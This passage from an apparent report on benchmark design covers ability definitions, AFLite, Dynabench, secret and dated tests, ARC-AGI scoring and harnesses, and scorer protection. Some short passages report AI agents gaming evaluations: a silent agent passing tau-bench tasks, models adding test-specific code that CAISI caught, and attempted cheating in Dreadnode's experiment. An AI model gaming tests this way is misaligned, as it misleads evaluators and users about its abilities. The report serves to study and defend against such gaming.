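Researchers found most of the faults described so far only after a benchmark was in use. Designers have also tried to prevent such faults with rules about what to measure, which questions to keep, how to keep those questions unfamiliar and how to protect the scorer. Evidence supports several of these rules, but all have drawbacks.

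### Define the ability first

It is hard to check whether a score measures an ability that nobody has defined exactly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how often benchmark makers define the ability they test. They searched more than 46,000 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and selected 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered the same questions about each one.

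| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the score measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human scores | 32.4% |
| An estimate of uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. For example, researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" means, so two benchmarks for it can rank models differently without either being wrong.

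More than a quarter of the benchmarks also relied at least partly on questions that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so the score is a poor guide to how a model handles larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

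1. Define the ability, and measure its parts separately if it has several.
2. Measure nothing else, such as skill at producing an unusual answer format.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by holding some questions back.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors that models make.
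8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability.

Studying models' errors can reveal a fault in the test that the scores don't show. If models fail a mathematics test mainly because they write the answer in the wrong format, the test is partly measuring formatting.

When Bean and colleagues applied their list to GSM8K, they judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics. They were less comfortable treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a single score doesn't separate the three.

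The review is good evidence of what benchmark papers report, though two reviewers who examined the same paper agreed only moderately. It doesn't show that following the recommendations makes scores more trustworthy. SNLI clearly defined entailment, contradiction and neutrality, but a model could still guess many of the answers from the hypotheses alone. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that appear in launch announcements.

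Following the first recommendation costs little money, but it usually means making a narrower claim. A test of "school arithmetic" will probably attract less attention than a test of "reasoning", even if the questions are the same.

### Remove easy cues with a filter

Once designers have questions, they can search them for cues. Counting words, as Gururangan and colleagues did with SNLI, finds only cues that are particular words. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, a filter that can also find subtler cues.

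Online workers wrote 77,000 pronoun questions in the style of Winograd schemas, and other workers checked them, which left 53,000. The researchers used 6,000 of these to train a RoBERTa model and then discarded them. The trained model converted each of the other 47,000 questions into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the model has extracted from the text. AFLite then worked in rounds:

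1. It picked 10,000 questions at random and trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from the embeddings.
2. It tested that classifier on all the remaining questions.
3. It repeated this until it had 64 classifiers, each trained on a different random selection.
4. For each question, it calculated the share of correct predictions, counting only classifiers that had not trained on that question.
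5. It removed the 500 questions with the highest shares, provided that the share was at least 75%.
6. It started again with the remaining questions, and stopped when a round removed fewer than 500.

Removing questions gradually helps the filter avoid reversing a cue instead of eliminating it. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 two-choice questions, and an irrelevant cue points to the right answer in 800 of them. Deleting those 800 all at once would leave 200 questions in which the cue always points to the wrong answer, so a system could learn to pick the other one. If the filter removes a few at a time and retrains its classifiers, it should stop finding the cue useful when about 200 questions of each kind are left. By then it will have removed 600 questions, most of which may have had no other flaw.

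AFLite removed a sentence about a monkey that loves playing with balls but ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A system can match the positive word "exciting" to the balls, which the monkey loves, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. AFLite kept a sentence in which Robert gets up at nine and Samuel gets up at six, and the system must work out who has less time to get ready for school.

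Only 12,282 questions remained. To measure the effect, Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the embeddings of questions whose answer was the first option with those whose answer was the second. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups, which is zero when two distributions are identical, fell from 2.53 to 0.12. A filter based on word counts reduced it only to 2.42, about as little as deleting questions at random. This is strong evidence that AFLite removed the cues it targeted, but weaker evidence about other cues, because the researchers measured the result with the same embeddings they had used for filtering.

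AFLite also removes easy questions regardless of why they are easy. The embeddings came from RoBERTa, a capable model that had been trained on similar questions, so a classifier might predict an answer correctly because the embeddings captured an irrelevant cue or because they captured the meaning of the sentence.

AFLite also weakened the protection that pairing gives Winograd schemas, because it often removed only one sentence of a pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the filtered questions have no partner, while Kocijan and colleagues put the share at slightly more than half. They also report that many of the filtered sentences do not meet the criteria for a Winograd schema.

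WinoGrande was at first harder for models than the original schemas. The best model scored 79.1% on it, compared with 94.0% for people, while a similar model scored 90.1% on the originals. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 87.5%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), a study of the benchmark. Another system, UNICORN, reached 91.2%, and Kocijan and colleagues thought it did so despite little progress in common-sense reasoning. If they are right, the filter only delayed the point at which models could score well without that ability.

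### Ask people to fool a model

On Dynabench, a website that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, people write new questions for a current model, whereas a filter can only choose among existing ones. Writers see the model's answers immediately and try to find questions that the model gets wrong but another person would get right. Other people check the successful questions, which then go into a new dataset. Developers train a stronger model, and writers try to fool that model in the next round.

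When people write new questions aimed at a different model each round, they can look for weaknesses that no filter has been designed to find, and the test gets harder as models improve. But this method needs a steady supply of paid or volunteer writers, and scores from different rounds are not comparable because both the questions and the target model change.

Samuel Bowman and George Dahl argued in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that collecting questions a current model gets wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. Such a collection leaves out skills that the task requires but the current model already has. A later model might lack one of those skills and still score well, so being hard for one model doesn't make a test a valid measure of the ability.

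Choosing questions because they fool one model also skews comparisons between models, since it puts that model at a disadvantage against others with different weaknesses. WinoGrande's filter used RoBERTa, which was also among the best models tested on it, so the filter may account for some of the difference between RoBERTa's scores on the original schemas and on WinoGrande.

Keeping only the questions that a model fails can also raise a benchmark's share of faulty questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 two-choice questions have the wrong official answer, and a model correctly solves 90% of all the questions. It misses 95 of the 950 sound questions. On the 50 faulty ones, it gives the true answer 45 times, and the scorer marks each of these as an error. If the designer keeps only the 140 questions marked as errors, about a third of them are faulty, compared with 5% of the original set.

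Dynabench's human checks are meant to catch such questions, but they must be very accurate to succeed. Bowman and Dahl preferred to work directly on validity, reliable answers and enough questions to tell strong systems apart. They also wanted benchmarks to discourage socially harmful biases. Their advice is sensible, but it includes no procedure as definite as AFLite's.

### Keep the questions secret or recent

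Well-chosen questions lose value once models have seen them. The simplest protection is to keep the answers, or the whole test, secret. Secrecy prevents direct copying, but Blum and Hardt showed that repeated scoring can still reveal a little about a hidden test.

Secrecy can also lead researchers to use the less protected part of a benchmark. The official answers to WinoGrande's test questions are not public, and *WinoWhat* reports that researchers have therefore tended to publish results on the validation questions, whose answers are public.

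Testing commercial models can also leak hidden questions, because the models run on their developers' computers and an evaluator has to send the questions there. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzles are described below, therefore keeps two hidden sets for its newest benchmark. It uses one to test commercial models and accepts a small risk of leaks. It reserves the other for a contest and shares it with only a few partners.

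The main drawback of a secret test is that outsiders can't check it. One SWE-bench Verified task required the name `get_annotation` without mentioning it in the instructions. Programmers could see this because the task's tests were public. A hidden task with the same fault could lower scores for years without anyone outside noticing.

This problem is greatest when a model's developer also writes the secret test. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The announcement did not describe how OpenAI had built or checked the test, or include results for other companies' models. The questions may be excellent and free of contamination, but readers cannot check this for themselves.

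Benchmarks with dated questions are easier for outsiders to check. LiveCodeBench (Jain et al., 2024) collects programming contest problems along with their publication dates. An evaluator can limit the test to problems published after a model's training data ends, and can also compare the model's scores on problems from before and after that date. A sudden drop suggests that the model had seen the older problems, especially if other models do equally well on both groups. Jain and colleagues found such a drop for some models.

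Testing a model only on problems published after its training data ends requires knowing that date, which developers don't always disclose precisely. To compare two models, an evaluator must use only problems that are new to both, which may leave few of them. On 100 problems, the score of a model that can solve half of them has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a lead of a few points could easily be due to chance. Recent contest problems may also be harder than older ones, or similar enough to them that practice on the old ones helps. A model with internet access can also look up solutions posted after its training data ends.

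### Test learning on unfamiliar tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed the more ambitious rule of measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which some rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles should be of little use. Solving a puzzle should require only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry.

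The first large contest, on Kaggle in 2020, drew 913 teams. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning system solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with brute-force search. Its programmer had written a library of small operations on grids. The system tried combinations of these operations until one turned every example input into the matching output, then applied that combination to the new grid. A library of 100 operations allows a million three-step programs, which a computer can test quickly.

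A person had supplied the useful operations in advance, and the computer tried an enormous number of programs built from them. The system solved puzzles it had never seen, so it had not cheated in any ordinary sense. But its score was poor evidence of efficient learning, because the scoring ignored how many programs it had tried. Similar methods dominated the benchmark for the next three years.

Search can still solve some puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version released in March 2025. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 system with no neural network that scores 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles. Simple pattern detectors guide its evolutionary search, making it more selective than the 2020 winner.

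Systems based on neural networks improved much faster. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score on the first version rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. Many of the gains came from test-time training, in which a system briefly trains on the examples in each new puzzle before answering. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's winning system earned this score offline, on hidden puzzles.

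The contest also avoided one fault that Shieber saw in the Loebner Prize, since its grand prize went unpaid until a system passed 85%.

### Practising for puzzles nobody has seen

By 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believed that leading models had been overfitted to the first two versions, whether or not their developers intended it. The hidden puzzles differed from the public ones but had the same general style. A developer could have a model invent more puzzles in that style and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. After millions of such puzzles, few of the hidden ones would differ much from those used in training.

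The ARC Prize Foundation found a hint of this in a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the instructions did not mention ARC-AGI or say which number meant which colour. The model's reasoning still used ARC-AGI's convention, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta, so it had very probably seen ARC-AGI material in training. This doesn't show that it had trained on millions of imitations, or how many points it gained from whatever it had seen.

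ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the 25 public ones. Apart from some easy opening levels, it rejected any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries. It also had ten members of the public try each game, and at least two of them had to complete it.

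The scoring is meant to penalise brute force. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the system's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes only one fifteenth of the score.

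Only moves in the game count as actions. A system that has worked out the rules can search through thousands of possible moves internally before making one. The formula therefore measures how efficiently a system explores, but not how much computation it uses. The foundation reports the cost of each run separately.

At release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of four leading models. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored 6.7%.

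### Two scores for the same model

The foundation initially decided to exclude harnesses, software around a model that helps it with the task, from its official ranking because it feared they would contain their programmers' understanding of the games. In one test, a specially built harness raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of a public game from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

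OpenAI objected to a different feature of the official setup. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it attributed the low scores of its GPT-5.6 Sol model largely to forgetting. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

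OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and had the software compress old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text, according to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) ("Two OpenAI improvements raise GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score by 188%").

The foundation now publishes results for both setups. In the standard setup, only the notes a model selects are carried forward. The adapted setup uses software suited to the model's provider, which also preserves the model's private reasoning and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, shows how much the choice of setup affected results at different levels of reasoning effort.

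| Reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal when the model's earlier reasoning was discarded, but made almost no difference when it was kept. This fits OpenAI's explanation that the model was rederiving what it had already worked out.

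In November the newer GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* ("GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but users point out flaws", 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives its score in both setups, along with those of two competitors.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
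| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### What the gap means

Because the formula squares efficiency, a model that completed every level with 19% more actions than the human baseline would score about 70%. A model that left many late levels unfinished could get the same score. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores therefore does not mean that it failed 30% of the games in the standard setup.

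GPT-6 Astra's earlier result depended on both the model and the setup, although the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits only the setup. The adapted setup added 37 points to the model's best standard score. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also kept its reasoning and compressed its history in OpenAI's test, scored only 38.3%, about 60 points less than GPT-6 Astra in the adapted setup. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have differed in other ways, but memory alone evidently isn't enough to win these games. Even in the standard setup, the best score rose from 0.50% to 81.2% between March and November.

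The adapted setup is a trick if it helps only on the test. But it lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, which is useful in almost any long task, and people who play the games can remember their reasoning too. According to ARC Prize, the adapter also gives the model no hints about the games. This makes it quite different from the harness that raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on one game but did not improve its score on another.

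The adapted score is therefore the better guide to what a model can do with its developer's tools. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under equal conditions, although those conditions may suit some models better than others. Publishing both is better than choosing one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% in its opening summary and said the model "saturates" the benchmark, without giving the 62.7% beside it.

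Neither score shows whether models had practised on similar games, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they did. The foundation wants to test systems without special preparation, but developers have known the format since March and could generate large numbers of practice games, just as they could generate puzzles. The hidden games are less like the public ones this time, so practice should help less.

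Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the result is impressive and welcomes signs that the model builds explicit rules for each game. He thinks it is unproven how robust that ability is, and expects the model to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. Testing the same models on a new kind of unfamiliar task would provide some evidence. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas.

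The drawback of this design rule is that unfamiliar tasks soon become familiar. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 lasted less than two, and a model came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 within six months. The foundation had to set up a game studio to build the third version, and it tested games on people in San Francisco three times a week.

### Protect the scorer

Zhu and colleagues found that a silent agent passed many τ-bench tasks. They wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help designers catch tasks that an agent can pass without doing the work. It covers whether a task requires the ability it is meant to test, whether the scorer passes an agent only when it has done the task, and whether the benchmark's makers report its known weaknesses.

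Many of the checks are simple to run, such as confirming that a correct reference solution passes, that an agent which does nothing fails, and that agents can't reach the answers. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on servers, and reported that the resulting repairs reduced how much it overestimated agents. This is some evidence that the checklist helps, but it comes from only one benchmark, repaired by the people who wrote the checklist.

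Separating the agent from the scorer is a stronger protection. For a programming task, it could work like this:

1. The agent works on a computer that contains neither the hidden tests nor the original fix.
2. When it finishes, the evaluator copies only its patch to a fresh computer.
3. The scorer runs the tests there and records the results somewhere that the patched program can't write to.

The benchmarks that best withstood BenchJack's attacks after repair had this kind of separation from the start. Separation is harder to achieve when the result is the state of a live system, such as a server or a booking database. It also doesn't fix weak tests, because a patch that handles only the one input the tests check will pass no matter which computer runs them.

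### Read the transcripts and agree on the rules

CAISI's records include cases of models adding such test-specific code. Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing transcripts to catch such cases. They also advise evaluators to close loopholes, state clear rules in the task, and agree on which tools and sources agents may use for each benchmark.

Detailed instructions with a penalty greatly reduced attempted cheating in Dreadnode's experiment, which is good evidence for stating rules. Common rules also make different evaluators' results easier to compare, but strict ones may exclude tools that people would use in practice.

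Publishing transcripts lets outsiders look for problems the evaluators missed, which is how programmers discovered that IQuest-Coder had copied fixes. But publishing them conflicts with keeping questions secret, because a transcript usually contains the task and often a solution. An evaluator with a hidden test could publish transcripts for a sample of questions and then retire those questions, but would have to keep writing replacements.

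### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra wants the evidence to accompany the score. He argues for a single norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", and lists what the trail should contain:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which details the tests require without stating them
- what the makers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

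Ganhotra illustrates the need with an imaginary engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director doesn't know that some of the tasks may have been in the model's training data, or that some tests checked for requirements missing from the task descriptions. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which external benchmark results had become a routine part of choosing a model.

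The second score would probably be the most useful item. For SWE-Bench Pro, it would show whether the ranking changes without the broken tasks, which outsiders can't work out from OpenAI's audit.

The idea is still a proposal, so there is no record yet of how well it works. Developers have adopted parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have added notes about possible memorisation to their published scores, but Ganhotra objects that they still advertise those scores.

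An audit trail could also help people game the test, because developers could learn from a public list of unstated requirements exactly which function names the hidden tests expect. Designers could avoid this by repairing the task descriptions or removing the faulty tasks before publishing the list, which would also improve the benchmark.

Ganhotra would hold companies' internal benchmarks to the same standard. It may be hardest to apply there, since a company that publishes its questions loses the protection of secrecy. The company could instead let an outside auditor examine the test and publish the findings without the questions. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but would no longer depend only on the company whose model is being scored.
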